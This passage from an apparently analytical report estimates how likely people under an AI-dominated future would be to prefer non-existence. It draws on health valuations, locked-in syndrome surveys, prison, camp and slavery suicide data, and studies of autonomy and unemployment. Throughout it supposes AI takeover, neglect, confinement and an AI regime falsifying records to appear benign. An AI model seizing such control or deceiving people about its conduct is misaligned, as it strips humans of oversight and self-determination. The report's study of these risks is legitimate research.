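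The answers would give all three probabilities defined at the start. Suppose, for illustration, that a respondent assigns 70%, 15%, 8%, 5% and 2% to the five ranges. P(most | D) is the sum of the last two, or 7%. Multiplying each probability by the midpoint of its range and adding the results gives a P(one | D) of about 9%. If the respondent also gives AI domination a 30% chance, P(D and most) is 0.30 × 0.07, or about 2%.

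To check for framing effects, half of the respondents could instead estimate the probability that one randomly chosen person has the preference. If their average differed greatly from the P(one | D) calculated for the other half, readers should not put much trust in either figure. A separate question about extinction should come first, so that respondents are less likely to count extinction in their answers about the preference. The survey should also make clear that it concerns hypothetical people, and should not ask respondents to judge their own lives.

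A useful survey would include doctors, psychologists and people who have lived with confinement, poverty or chronic pain, as well as AI researchers. AI researchers may know how an AI is likely to treat people, but the other groups would know more about how people judge their lives under such conditions.

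## When do people today judge a life worse than death?

Nobody has lived under AI rule, but health researchers have spent decades asking people which conditions they consider worse than death. Health services need the answers to choose between treatments that lengthen life and treatments that improve it. They also give some idea of how bad an AI-dominated future would have to be for people to prefer not to exist.

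### Trading years of life

Health economists score states of health on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is no better or worse than being dead. They usually find the scores with the *time trade-off*, in which people imagine living ten years in a given state of poor health and compare that with a shorter life in full health. An interviewer changes the length of the healthy life until the two seem equally good. Someone who finds six healthy years as good as ten years with severe arthritis gives severe arthritis a score of 6/10, or 0.6.

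This fails if someone would choose death over ten years in the state, because they would prefer even a Life A of zero years to Life B. *The EQ-5D-5L valuation study for Trinidad and Tobago* uses a common solution, a "lead-time" version of the task. In this version, Life B starts with ten years in full health, so people have healthy time to give up.

Suppose a woman considers being bedridden and in extreme pain. She finds ten healthy years followed by ten years in this state exactly as good as seven healthy years with nothing afterwards. She would therefore sacrifice three healthy years to avoid the ten bad ones. If *v* is the score for a year in the bad state, then:

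10 × 1 + 10 × *v* = 7 × 1

So *v* is −0.3, and every year in the state makes her life worse overall. If she were willing to give up all ten healthy years, *v* would be −1, the lowest score the task allows.

Researchers often describe health states with the EQ-5D, a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The newer version has five levels of severity for each, which makes 5⁵ = 3,125 states. Researchers interview people about some of these states and estimate scores for the rest with a statistical model. The resulting list of scores is called a "value set".

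The share of health states scored below zero, meaning worse than death, varies widely between value sets. *Valuing health-related quality of life* reports 5.1% for a set made for England and 34.6% for an older British set based on a three-level questionnaire. Part of this gap probably comes from the method rather than from greater tolerance of illness. The older study used a different task for the worst states, in which people compared dying at once with spending some years in the bad state and the rest in full health. *EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Vasan Thakumar, 2026) reports that an independent review criticised how the researchers conducted some of the interviews for the England set, although this criticism remains contested.

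A newer British value set, based on interviews with 1,200 adults, gives the worst possible health state a score of −0.567 (Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan, 2026, *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*). This is close to the −0.594 in the older British set and much lower than the −0.285 in the England set.

People's answers also depend on the circumstances they imagine around an illness. *Does context matter?* compared answers given without context to answers about someone with three months to live and little support.

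| Country | States worse than death, no context | With three months to live and limited support |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 15.5% | 32.5% |
| Ireland | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom | 12.2% | 24.6% |

The share at least doubled in every country. The scenario combined a short life expectancy with poor support, so these figures don't separate the two effects. But they suggest that the same illness could seem much worse under neglect than under generous care.

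These are percentages of states, and few people are in the worst ones. Using the new British scores, Cheng and colleagues estimate that 1.2% of adults in England are in a state worse than death. The true share is probably higher, because their data cover only private households, not care homes.

Some people in a state scored as worse than death would probably disagree with the score. *People in states worse than dead* (Bernfort, Gerdle and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey sent to 10,000 Swedes aged 65 or over, which received 6,611 valid responses. By the older British scores, 1.8% of respondents were in a state worse than death. Of that group, about 45% called themselves happy or fairly happy, and fewer than 15% were very dissatisfied with their lives.

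Only about 1% of the sample was both in such a state and unhappy, and many unhappy people still want to live. But the share of older Swedes who would prefer to have no more life could still be higher than 1%. Someone in good health may prefer this because of grief or loneliness, which the EQ-5D does not cover. It also has no question about freedom, so a healthy person in light custody could get a perfect score.

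### What hospital patients thought would be worse than death

One might expect better answers from people who are already ill, since the general public may know little about serious illness. Emily Rubin and her colleagues interviewed 180 patients at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania for *States worse than death among hospitalized patients with serious illnesses* (2016). The patients were all at least 60 and had advanced cancer, heart failure or severe lung disease, according to the Penn Gazette. They rated conditions on a five-point scale from "worse than death" to "much better than death".

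| Condition | Patients who rated it equal to or worse than death |
|---|---|
| Bowel and bladder incontinence | 68.9% |
| Needing a breathing tube to live | 67.2% |
| Needing a feeding tube to live | 55.6% |
| Needing care from others all the time | 53.9% |

The seriously ill patients surveyed were more pessimistic about some disabilities than others. More than 70% thought living in a wheelchair would be somewhat or much better than death, according to HealthExec's *Survey asks seriously ill patients*.

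The percentages in the table overstate how many patients would prefer death, because they include people who answered "neither better nor worse". According to the Penn Gazette, slightly more than half considered incontinence strictly worse than death. That is still surprisingly high, since many people live with incontinence and evidently want to keep living.

In *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?*, a blog post for CHIBE, a behavioural economics centre at the University of Pennsylvania, Rubin warns against taking the patients' answers literally. Most of the patients did not have the conditions they rated, and people are poor at predicting how they would feel in a new situation. The interviewers also described each condition by a single feature. A patient who hears only "incontinence" may think about the humiliation and forget that he could still see his friends,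 or may picture a general collapse of his health. Rubin still thinks doctors should pay attention to how many patients find such losses of control intolerable.

### People with locked-in syndrome

Locked-in syndrome, usually caused by a brainstem stroke, sounds much worse than most of the conditions in Rubin's survey. It leaves people conscious but almost completely paralysed and unable to speak. Many communicate by blinking or moving their eyes up and down. Some later recover a little speech or movement. With good medical care, people with the syndrome can live for decades.

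*A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome* (Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues, 2011) invited 168 members of a French patients' association to fill in a questionnaire. Patients rated their wellbeing from −5, as bad as the worst period of their lives, to +5, as good as the best period before they became ill. Of the 65 patients whose answers were complete enough to analyse, 47 (72%) gave a rating of zero or higher, which the study classified as happy. Their median rating was +3. The other 18, classified as unhappy, had a median of −4. Four of the 59 people who answered a question about euthanasia (7%) wished for it.

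However, 58% of the patients, including about half of the happy ones, said they would not want doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped. Someone can enjoy their life and still refuse an emergency treatment that might leave them in a worse condition, so this doesn't show that these patients would rather be dead. But Bruno and colleagues admit that it makes the reports of happiness harder to interpret.

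A more serious problem is that 103 of the 168 people are missing from the analysis. Of these, 77 never replied and 26 did not answer essential questions. Those 26 had more pain and less education than the people in the final sample. A critic on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics adds that the survey could not include the worst affected, who cannot communicate at all. The patients also needed a helper to fill in the form, and it may be hard to tell the person who looks after you every day that you are miserable. Bruno and colleagues acknowledge that most of these biases would make the results look too positive.

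If all 103 missing people were unhappy, only 28% of the members would be happy. Under the less extreme assumption that they were twice as likely to be unhappy as people in the final sample, about 45% of all members would be unhappy, and a small majority would still be happy. Similarly, if the people who didn't answer the euthanasia question were twice as likely to wish for it as those who did, the share wishing for it would rise from 7% to about 11%. France did not allow euthanasia at the time, which may also have affected the answers. The exact percentages are unreliable, but the survey is good evidence that many people with this condition value their lives.

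People who had been locked in for longer were more likely to be happy. Either patients become happier with time, or unhappy patients die sooner and drop out of the sample. Following the same people for several years helps to separate these explanations. *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 39 patients in 2007 and again in 2013. Summarising the results, *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* reports that nearly 75% had a stable or improved quality of life, and that how physically handicapped patients were in 2007 did not predict their quality of life in 2013. This makes it less likely that deaths alone explain the pattern, although the study includes only people who survived and answered twice.

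### The disability paradox

Many people with severe disabilities report a good life even though outsiders assume that they must be miserable, a finding that Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) called the "disability paradox". They interviewed 153 people with disabilities, and just over half of those with serious and persistent ones described their quality of life as good or excellent. Even carers and relatives tend to underestimate the quality of life of patients with locked-in syndrome, according to *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* (Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, 2023).

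One explanation is that people adapt. After losing an ability, they can find other things to enjoy and come to care less about what they have lost. A keen runner who becomes paralysed might get more from music or from following her grandchildren's lives. Bruno and colleagues suggest that the unhappy patients are those who cannot let go of the needs and values of their previous lives. They note that adaptation can take as long as a year, so they recommend telling newly affected patients that they have a considerable chance of a happy life, and postponing any decision about ending their lives.

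Another explanation is that patients use the rating scale differently. A man who gives his life seven out of ten may mean that it is going well for someone who is paralysed. In that case, he hasn't recovered as much as his rating suggests. Bruno and colleagues tried to avoid this by having patients compare their present lives with the best and worst periods of their own past. But people who become paralysed may remember their earlier lives as happier than they were, which would make their current ratings too low.

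The paradox may also arise partly because outsiders misjudge what life with paralysis is like. Someone who imagines being paralysed will probably think of everything they could no longer do, and overlook the conversations, books and jokes they could still enjoy. They may also picture the terrible first weeks rather than life years later. Bruno's patients had lived with the condition for a median of eight years.

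This may not explain the whole difference between Rubin's patients and Bruno's. Most of Rubin's patients thought needing constant care would be no better than death, while most of Bruno's needed a great deal of care and were happy. But Rubin's patients were older, and many were approaching the end of their lives. The two groups also answered different questions. Bruno's patients mostly described their happiness, and when asked about resuscitation, more than half preferred to be allowed to die. A fairer test would give the same time trade-off question to people who live with a condition and to people who only imagine it. Bernfort and colleagues recommend this kind of research, but note that it would be difficult to include people in very poor health.

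People who try to predict how life under AI would feel are, like Rubin's patients, imagining an unfamiliar life by focusing on what it would lack, so they will probably judge it to be worse than it would be to live. This lesson applies less well to futures in which people are neglected or treated with hostility. Most of Bruno's patients lived at home with a partner, and 82% were comfortable with their personal relationships. People in those futures might lose the home life and relationships that helped these patients adapt. Whether approval that results from adaptation should count as evidence of a good life is a separate question.

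### Where is zero on a scale of life satisfaction?

Health is only one part of a life, so some researchers have looked for the neutral point on a 0 to 10 scale of overall life satisfaction. This point matters to the Happier Lives Institute, which evaluates charities by their effect on wellbeing, because it changes the estimated value of saving a life. Suppose a charity saves someone who will live another thirty years with a life satisfaction of 3. If the neutral point is 2, the benefit is (3 − 2) × 30 = 30 points. If it is 5, the result is (3 − 5) × 30 = −60 points, and saving this person would count as harming them.

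*Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (Dupret and Plant, 2026) collects the available estimates. They come from the institute's own pilot survey, the research organisation IDinsight, and unpublished work by Peasgood and colleagues, by Moss at Rethink Priorities, and by Jamison and colleagues.

| Survey | What people had to judge | Sample | Neutral point |
|---|---|---|---|
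| IDinsight | When life is worse than dying | 70, Ghana and Kenya | 0.56 |
| Happier Lives Institute | When life is no longer worth living | 79, UK | 1.26 |
| Peasgood and colleagues | A time trade-off | 75, UK | 2.00 |
| Jamison and colleagues | Policies that save people from dying | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | 2.39 |
| Moss | When they would prefer being alive to being dead | 35, probably UK | 2.49 |
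| Jamison and colleagues | Policies that save people from non-existence | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | 2.54 |
| Happier Lives Institute | Where satisfaction and dissatisfaction balance | 128, UK | 5.30 |
| Moss | The lowest acceptable level for living an extra year | 101, probably UK | 6.05 |

The eight estimates average 2.82, but they come from very different questions. The two highest come from questions about when people are neither satisfied nor dissatisfied, and about what they would find acceptable. The six that concern death, non-existence or whether life is worth living average only 1.87. So people seem to think someone can be quite dissatisfied with their life and still be better off alive.

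Most of the samples are tiny. Jamison and colleagues surveyed many more people, but their questions mixed several definitions of wellbeing. The estimate from Ghana and Kenya is also hard to interpret. People there may set a low threshold because they have learned to value life under difficult conditions, or because they object to calling any life worse than death. With 70 respondents, the estimate could also be low partly by chance.

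Dupret and Plant don't think surveys alone can settle where the neutral point is. If a good life is a happy one, the natural neutral point is the middle of a *happiness* scale, where someone is neither happy nor unhappy. If a good life is one the person is satisfied with, individuals may be entitled to set the neutral point themselves. Dupret and Plant suggest that the two views might be compatible, because people may believe that someone with a life satisfaction of 2 is about as happy as unhappy.

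This report's definition of a strong preference for non-existence lets each person set their own threshold, so the lower estimates are more relevant. If those estimates are roughly right, an AI-dominated future in which most people rate their lives at 3 or 4 would be sad, but most of those people would probably still prefer to exist. Satisfaction would have to fall much further for most people to prefer non-existence.

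### Skipping hours and reliving years

Another way to find the neutral point is to ask people about individual moments. In chapter 9 of *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill describes research in which psychologists contacted people at random times and asked whether they would skip what they were doing if they could. On average, people would have skipped about 40% of their day.

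Wanting to skip 40% of waking hours doesn't mean that those hours are worse than nothing. Someone may want to skip a pleasant train journey because they are impatient to see a friend. And even if the skipped hours are bad, the other hours can easily make up for them. Suppose a person is awake for 16 hours and would skip 6.4 of them. If each skipped hour is worth −1 and each of the other 9.6 is worth +2, the total is 19.2 − 6.4 = +12.8, so the day is good overall.

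These studies could still be relevant to AI-dominated futures, because people probably want to skip work and chores more than meals with friends. If machines did all the work, many of the hours people now want to skip would disappear. But idle hours can be tedious too, particularly for people who cannot choose how to fill them.

MacAskill also discusses surveys of whether people would live their lives again. A character in David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779) claims that nobody would want to repeat the last ten or twenty years of their life, though they all expect the next twenty to be better. If he is right, willingness to relive the past is a poor test of whether people want to go on living. They may refuse to repeat the past because it would be boring, or because it included a terrible illness, and still look forward to next year.

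### Pain, depression, hopelessness and feeling like a burden

Pain is one of four problems that seem especially likely to make people prefer having no more life. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from the Office of Health Economics, reports that pain remains the biggest concern overall in the new British value set. It also reports that anxiety and depression now carry more weight than they did in the 1990s, while mobility and self-care carry less, though changes in the questionnaire and the interviews may explain some of this.

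Severe pain is probably harder to adapt to than paralysis, because it keeps interrupting whatever a person tries to enjoy. It can also go unnoticed. In the *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 49% of 51 participants were in pain, and most of them had not told the clinical staff. An AI that provided generous care could detect such pain and might find treatments that doctors don't have today. People neglected by AI could lose even the painkillers and anaesthetics that are now routine.

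Depression is especially closely linked to the wish to die. Chochinov and colleagues (1995) interviewed 200 terminally ill patients in Canada and found that 44.5% had at least occasionally wished that death would come soon, but only 8.5% had a serious and persistent desire for it. Of that smaller group, 59% were depressed, compared with 8% of the other patients. Two weeks later, the researchers were able to interview six patients from the smaller group again, and the desire had weakened in four. Depression is often treatable and can make people far too pessimistic about their future, so many wishes to die that arise from it would not count as settled and informed.

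A takeover could cause a lot of depression, since most survivors might have lost friends and family. Much of it would probably ease over the following years, especially if people had good medical care and each other's company. The first generation could therefore be much more likely than later ones to strongly prefer not to exist.

Hopelessness is more than a symptom of depression. Breitbart and colleagues (2000) studied 92 people who were dying of cancer and found that hopelessness and depression each helped to predict a desire for an earlier death, even after accounting for the other. AI rule might well be permanent, but people can have hopes for their children, their friendships or next summer without expecting humanity to regain control. Locked-in syndrome is often permanent too, and most of Bruno's patients were happy. Despair seems more likely if people expect their own lives to get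 worse, for example because an AI keeps reducing their supply of food. Estimating how much captivity adds to despair requires evidence about prisoners and others who have lost their freedom.

Finally, people may want to die for the sake of those who look after them. Essel, Akweongo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 28 people in Ghana about health states worse than death in *PP76 "It Is Better For Me To Die Than To Be Disgraced"*. Participants named states involving pain, anxiety or depression, and difficulty moving. One reason for preferring death was to avoid the cost to themselves and their families. A wish to die for other people's sake is not in itself a strong preference for non-existence.

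In generous care or comfortable light custody, machines could do the nursing and nobody's children would have to pay for it. People might then feel useless instead, with nothing to offer in return. Some evidence suggests that most could tolerate this. Among Bruno's patients, 72% were happy, though only 21% spent most of the day on activities they considered important. Under neglect, by contrast, a family short of food and medicine would have to care for its sick relatives without help, and those relatives would know how much the others were giving up for them.

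## How much does losing freedom change the wish to live?

Health questionnaires leave out freedom, yet people in every AI-dominated future have one thing in common, which is that they lose any say over the wider world. The effect of this loss is hard to measure because people who lose control usually lose other things too, such as income, safety or the company of their families. Prisoners, camp inmates and enslaved people have had very little control, in conditions that ranged from tolerable to murderous. The lives of nursing-home residents and people on state benefits are closer to what comfortable, light custody might be like.

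### Prisons

For people under severe domination, suicide rates are often the only figures available. *Suicide in prisons* (Fazel, Ramesh and Hawton, 2017) covers 24 high-income countries, where 3,906 prisoners died by suicide in 2011–14. The table gives annual suicides per 100,000 people in six of these countries.

| Country | Prisoners | General population aged 30–49 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 180 | 12.9 | 14.0 |
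| France | 176 | 19.3 | 9.1 |
| England and Wales | 83 | 13.6 | 6.1 |
| Spain | 43 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Poland | 24 | 24.6 | 1.0 |
| United States | 23 | 17.4 | 1.3 |

Male prisoners typically had more than three times the suicide rate of men of similar age outside prison, and female prisoners more than nine times the rate of women outside. But even in Norway, where the rate was highest, fewer than one prisoner in 500 died by suicide in a given year.

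Norway is known for humane prisons, so these rates don't rank countries by how bad their prisons are. Fazel and colleagues found no significant link between a country's prison suicide rate and overcrowding, staffing, spending per prisoner or the average length of imprisonment. With 20 countries at most in each comparison, they could easily have missed a real effect. They found that countries that imprison a smaller share of their people have higher prison suicide rates. For every 100 fewer prisoners per 100,000 inhabitants, the prison suicide rate was about 50 per 100,000 higher. A likely reason is that these countries mainly imprison people who have committed serious crimes or are mentally ill, and both groups have a high risk of suicide wherever they live. The link was weaker and no longer significant once they adjusted for overcrowding, spending and suicide in the general population.

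American figures suggest that long confinement is not the main cause either. Local jails, which mostly hold people awaiting trial or serving short sentences, had 45 suicides per 100,000 prisoners, compared with 16 in state prisons and 11 in federal ones. Part of this gap arises because the rates are based on the number of prisoners held on the day of the count, and far more people than that pass through a jail in a year. But people who have just been arrested also face shock and uncertainty, while long-term prisoners have had time to adjust.

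The rates for Norway and France probably exaggerate what light custody would do to an average person, because prisoners are more likely to have been at high risk already, and an AI that confined everyone would not be selecting such people. But most prisoners expect to get out, and people under a permanent AI regime might not, so the rates could also understate the effect.

### Camps and slavery

Concentration camps combined captivity with hunger, forced labour and terror. In *Suicide in Inmates in Nazis and Soviet Concentration Camps*, López-Muñoz and Cuerda-Galindo (2016) cite estimates that suicide was 10 to 30 times as common in the Nazi camps as in the general population. They also cite historians who think it was not especially common, because extreme danger strengthens the instinct to survive. They conclude that nobody can calculate a reliable rate. The SS, which ran the camps, recorded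 murders as suicides and some suicides as other kinds of death, and destroyed many of the files at the end of the war.

Even the figures for a single camp conflict. López-Muñoz and Cuerda-Galindo identified a total of 222 suicides at Sachsenhausen, near Berlin, but a historian they cite put the number at 33 a month in 1938, which would be 396 over a full year. They also give a rate of 11 suicides per 10,000 prisoners per year. This looks like the rate for the camp's whole existence, not for a single year. The Nazis detained more than 200,000 people there, according to Cuerda-Galindo, López-Muñoz and colleagues (2017) in *Study of deaths by suicide of homosexual prisoners*, and 222 in 200,000 is about 11 in 10,000.

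After the war, the Soviet secret police used the same site as a camp. About 12,000 prisoners died there of disease and hunger in five years, yet the recorded suicide rate was not significantly higher than outside. Suicide was unusually common in Germany around the end of the war, which makes the camp's rate look lower by comparison. It would be absurd to infer from this comparison that life in the camp was about as good as life outside.

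Expecting something terrible may affect people as much as living through it. In 1942, Berliners whom the Nazis classified as Jewish had a suicide rate of 1,480 per 100,000, 26 times that of other Berliners, and the suicides closely followed deportations to ghettos and camps. One estimate for the Łódź ghetto in the same year is 85 per 100,000, though others are several times higher. The populations also differed, since many of the Jews still in Berlin were elderly. Some researchers attribute the ghetto's lower rate to exhaustion and apathy, and others to a strong will to survive and resist.

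Enslaved people in the United States faced captivity for life, and their children inherited it. Using the 1850 census, the psychologist David Lester estimated that fewer than one in 100,000 died by suicide each year, well below the rate for white Americans. The National Humanities Center's *Suicide among Slaves* reports that Lester had difficulty finding unambiguous data on how enslaved people died.

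A small number of unrecorded suicides would greatly change the estimate. The census counted about 3.2 million enslaved people, so a rate below one per 100,000 means fewer than 32 recorded suicides. If owners had concealed another 64, the true rate would be at least three times as high. Owners had good reason to conceal suicides, because a suicide suggested cruelty and disgraced the owner. Defenders of slavery also used the supposed absence of suicide as proof that enslaved people were content, while abolitionists publicised cases to show they were not.

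Officials in Cuba, by contrast, investigated the matter and reported 1,337 suicides among enslaved people between 1839 and 1845. Cuba had roughly 320,000 to 440,000 enslaved people in the 1840s, so the rate was about 40 to 60 per 100,000 each year. Many of them had been born in Africa and had recently lost their homes and families, which probably explains part of the difference from the United States. The rest may be because Cuban officials counted suicides among enslaved people.

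Even so, the true American rate may have been low. *African American suffering and suicide under slavery*, a thesis from Montana State University, calls it "surprisingly low" and notes that suicide has also been uncommon in Africa and among people of African descent elsewhere. The thesis suggests that a cultural reluctance to see suicide as an option partly explains this. It adds that the suicides often followed worsening circumstances or a disappointed hope. Like the figures from Berlin and American jails, this suggests that sudden loss and dread are especially dangerous. A hard-fought takeover would involve a lot of both, which is another reason to expect the first generation to suffer most.

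### Why suicide rates are a weak measure

Very few of the people in these figures died by suicide, but we can't conclude that nearly all the others thought their lives were worth continuing. Solomon Northup, a free man whom kidnappers sold into slavery, wrote in 1853 that he had spent many hours thinking of death as a rest. He also wrote that while he was fighting off an attacker, life "was dear to me, enslaved and treated as I was". Neither remark shows what he would have concluded in a calmer moment, and we can infer even less from a suicide rate about people who left no memoir.

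People who strongly prefer non-existence can still have good reasons to live, such as their children or their religion. López-Muñoz and Cuerda-Galindo list family responsibilities and religious values among the things that protect people from suicide.

Hope can change how people judge the life ahead of them. In 1850, a convention of abolitionists in New York State wrote a letter urging enslaved Americans to stay alive so they could escape and serve God. People would have less hope of escape under an AI that nobody could overthrow, although the rules they live under could still improve.

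Captors also prevent suicides. A closely monitored prison may have a low suicide rate because prisoners have no opportunity, not because they want to live. An AI with enough cameras and robots could bring the rate to zero even among desperate people. The AI would also keep the records. Slaveholders and the SS both falsified their records, and an AI regime could have a similar interest in appearing benign.

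Other errors make the suicide rate too high as an estimate of F, the fraction of people who strongly prefer not to exist. Many suicides happen during a crisis or an episode of treatable depression, and the person might have been glad to be alive a year later. The rate is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for F. It is more useful for comparing similar groups whose deaths the same officials count in the same way.

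### Communities that run their own affairs

*Cultural Continuity as a Hedge Against Suicide in Canada's First Nations* (Chandler and Lalonde, 1998) made this kind of comparison, using youth suicides from 1987 to 1992 in nearly 200 First Nations, or Indigenous, communities in British Columbia. The study recorded whether each community had six markers of "cultural continuity": self-government, a claim to traditional lands, cultural facilities, and local control of schools, health services, and police and fire services.

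Young Indigenous people in the province had a suicide rate more than five times the national average. But more than half of the communities had no youth suicides, and over 90% of the deaths occurred in less than 10% of the communities. Each of the six markers was strongly associated with fewer suicides. Communities with all six had no suicides, while those with no markers had a rate more than ten times the national average.

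Small numbers exaggerate these contrasts. In a community with 50 young people, one suicide in six years produces an annual rate of 333 per 100,000. A community can also easily have no suicides by chance. If 100 suicides were distributed at random among 200 communities of equal size, about 61% of the communities would have none. But chance would not put 90% of the suicides in a tenth of the communities.

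Chandler and Lalonde repeated the analysis for 1993–2000 in *Cultural Continuity as a Moderator of Suicide Risk among Canada’s First Nations*. Again, more than half of the communities had no youth suicides, and about 90% of the youth suicides occurred in 12% of the communities. Generally, the same communities had high rates in both periods. This is good evidence of lasting differences between communities, although very small ones would tend to have no suicides in either period by chance alone. Adult suicide varied similarly across communities.

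It is harder to show that self-government causes the difference. Chandler and Lalonde tested whether poverty explained it, using an index based on unemployment, education, crowded housing and similar measures. The index's correlation with suicide was only 0.11, so it accounted for about 1% of the variation. But nearly all the communities were poor, and with so little variation in poverty, the correlation could be low even if poverty contributes to suicide. They themselves write that wholesale economic reform would be almost guaranteed to reduce suicide.

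Causation could also run the other way. Negotiating a land claim or taking over a school takes years of organised effort, which is much harder for a community that is losing its young people. Or milder forced assimilation might have left some communities with both stronger institutions and fewer suicides. Nobody can assign self-government at random, so no experiment can separate these explanations. The study is probably right that something about how communities function matters a great deal, but it doesn't show how much of this is control over their own affairs.

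Chandler and Lalonde explain their results more by continuity than by power. They think people need to see themselves as the same person over time to care about their own future, and that a culture does something similar for its members. In earlier research, Chandler and a colleague asked teenagers in a psychiatric hospital why Ebenezer Scrooge was still the same man after his change of heart, and why they themselves were the same people as before. Of the patients the hospital considered at risk of suicide, 85% could give no workable answer, while those not considered at risk could. That 85% was "all but two" of the group, which implies only about 13 teenagers.

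This theory resembles Williams's idea that people need desires that give them a reason to go on living. If the theory is right, AI rule would be most dangerous when it made people's skills, traditions and plans meaningless within a few years. Gradual disempowerment might do this as thoroughly as a takeover.

The study is also somewhat encouraging. Self-government gave these communities authority over their own schools, services and land, but not over the rest of Canada. If the markers do protect people, the protection comes from local control. An AI could let people run their own towns at very little risk to itself, even if they had no influence over the rest of the galaxy.

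Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer's *Happiness, Economy and Institutions* (2000) compared life satisfaction among 6,000 residents of Switzerland, where some cantons let citizens vote on many more decisions than others. Each additional point on a six-point index of these rights went with a 2.8-percentage-point rise in the share of people who were completely satisfied. Foreigners, who could not vote, benefited less, which suggests that citizens value having a say as well as getting better policies. Later researchers found that the effect was not robust once they accounted for language and religion. Even if the effect is real, it is tiny compared with the differences in British Columbia. Losing the vote in a safe and wealthy society would probably make few people wish they did not exist.

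### Small choices in a nursing home

Nursing-home residents are comfortable compared with prisoners, but other people decide much of their day. In *The Effects of Choice and Enhanced Personal Responsibility for the Aged* (1976), Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin tested whether a little more control would help. They studied 91 residents on two floors of a home in Connecticut. On one floor, the administrator told residents they were responsible for their own lives, and let them choose a plant to look after and which night to see a film. On the other floor, he stressed how well the staff would care for the residents. They also got plants and saw a film, but nurses watered the plants and staff chose the night.

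Three weeks later, 93% of the group with more responsibility had improved, according to combined ratings from residents, nurses and an interviewer, while 71% of the other group had declined. By the 18-month follow-up, 7 of the 47 residents in the first group had died (15%), compared with 13 of the 44 in the second (30%).

It would be remarkable if a talk and a plant halved the death rate, and they may not have. If the groups had the same underlying risk, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in eleven. Rodin and Langer originally reported much stronger statistical evidence and had to publish a correction. They also assigned whole floors to each group instead of individuals, so a kinder nurse or a bout of flu on one floor could have affected the result.

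Richard Schulz found in 1976 that the benefits of control might come from predictability. Students visited people in a retirement home, and some residents chose when the visits happened, while others were only told in advance. These two groups did about equally well, and both did better than residents who received visits at random or not at all. An AI custodian could therefore do people some good simply by being predictable. But the experiment had only 40 participants, and it tested advance notice of visits, which is very different from knowing when you will be allowed to leave.

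In a follow-up, Schulz and Barbara Hanusa (1978) found that after the visits stopped, the residents who had benefited most declined, while the others stayed about the same. Taking control away from people who are used to it may be worse than never giving it to them. If so, people who remember being free would suffer more under AI rule than people born under it.

These experiments measured health, activity and mood. Even taken at face value, they show that control makes life in a nursing home better, not that residents without it would rather not be alive. An AI that wanted people to thrive could also easily copy the successful treatment by letting them do some things for themselves.

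### Income, status and purpose

Many people would lose their jobs in an AI-dominated future, even if no one confined them. Unemployment is one of the best-studied causes of dissatisfaction with life. For *Unemployment Alters the Set Point for Life Satisfaction* (2004), Richard Lucas and colleagues followed more than 24,000 Germans for up to 15 years. Those who lost their jobs became much less satisfied with their lives and, on average, had not fully recovered even after finding new ones.

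Lost income explains only part of this. *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?* (Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann, 1998), which also used German data, found that unemployment itself did much more harm than the fall in income. A generous payment from an AI government might therefore leave most of the problem unsolved.

The remaining loss could be one of status, purpose or control over one's life. *Changing Identity: Retiring from Unemployment* (2014), by Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb, helps to separate these. It found that unemployed Germans became considerably more satisfied when they reached retirement, while people who retired from a job hardly changed. Someone who goes from unemployed to retired has no more to do than before, but is no longer expected to work.

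This suggests that much of the misery of unemployment is shame, which should shrink if nobody has a job. Andrew Clark (2003) similarly found that being unemployed in Britain hurt less if many other people in the region were also unemployed. But people whom machines had made unnecessary at 25 might not feel, as retired people can, that they have earned their rest. Whole societies could also feel humiliated by the AI systems that replaced them.

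Unemployed people's days also aren't as bad as their low life satisfaction suggests. For *Dissatisfied with Life but Having a Good Day* (2010), Knabe, Schöb and two colleagues asked employed and unemployed Germans how they had felt during the previous day. The unemployed felt somewhat worse during the same activities, but they spent more time on things they enjoyed and none at work, so the two groups felt about equally good on average.

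Purpose matters too, at least for people with very little else to do. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh, where the authorities severely restrict work and movement. The experiment compared people who received a simple paid job, the same money without work, or neither. The job improved wellbeing substantially more than the money did, and 66% of the workers were willing to keep working temporarily without pay.

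The refugees gained no political power and no freedom to leave, so meaningful activity can evidently do some good without either. It is less certain to help people living under an AI. The refugees' work was useful to someone, but if people learned that an AI had invented their tasks to keep them busy, the tasks might feel worse than idleness.

Guaranteed income has had mixed effects on well-being. In the largest American trial, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50. Sarah Miller and colleagues report in *Does Income Affect Health?* (2024) that stress and mental distress fell in the first year, but the improvement had disappeared by the second. In Finland, 2,000 unemployed people received an unconditional €560 a month in 2017 and 2018. They rated their lives at 7.3 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for other unemployed people.

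The Finnish payment was about the same size as the basic unemployment benefit it replaced. The main differences were that recipients didn't have to satisfy officials and could keep the money if they found work. The half-point gap may therefore reflect control more than income. But only about 31% of recipients and 20% of the comparison group answered the survey, and people who were pleased with the experiment may have been more likely to reply.

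These effects are small compared with the distance to the neutral point, where life stops being worth living. People in rich countries typically rate their lives at about 7 out of 10, and losing a job usually lowers this by about a point or less. Most survey estimates of the neutral point lie between about 0.5 and 2.5. Even if permanent unemployment lowered a rating of 7 by two points and the loss of self-government lowered it by another, the rating would still be 4. People who already rate their lives at 3 or 4 would be much more likely to fall below the neutral point, so comfortable dependence could raise P(one | D), the chance that a randomly chosen person would prefer not to exist, while leaving P(most | D), the chance that most people would, close to zero.

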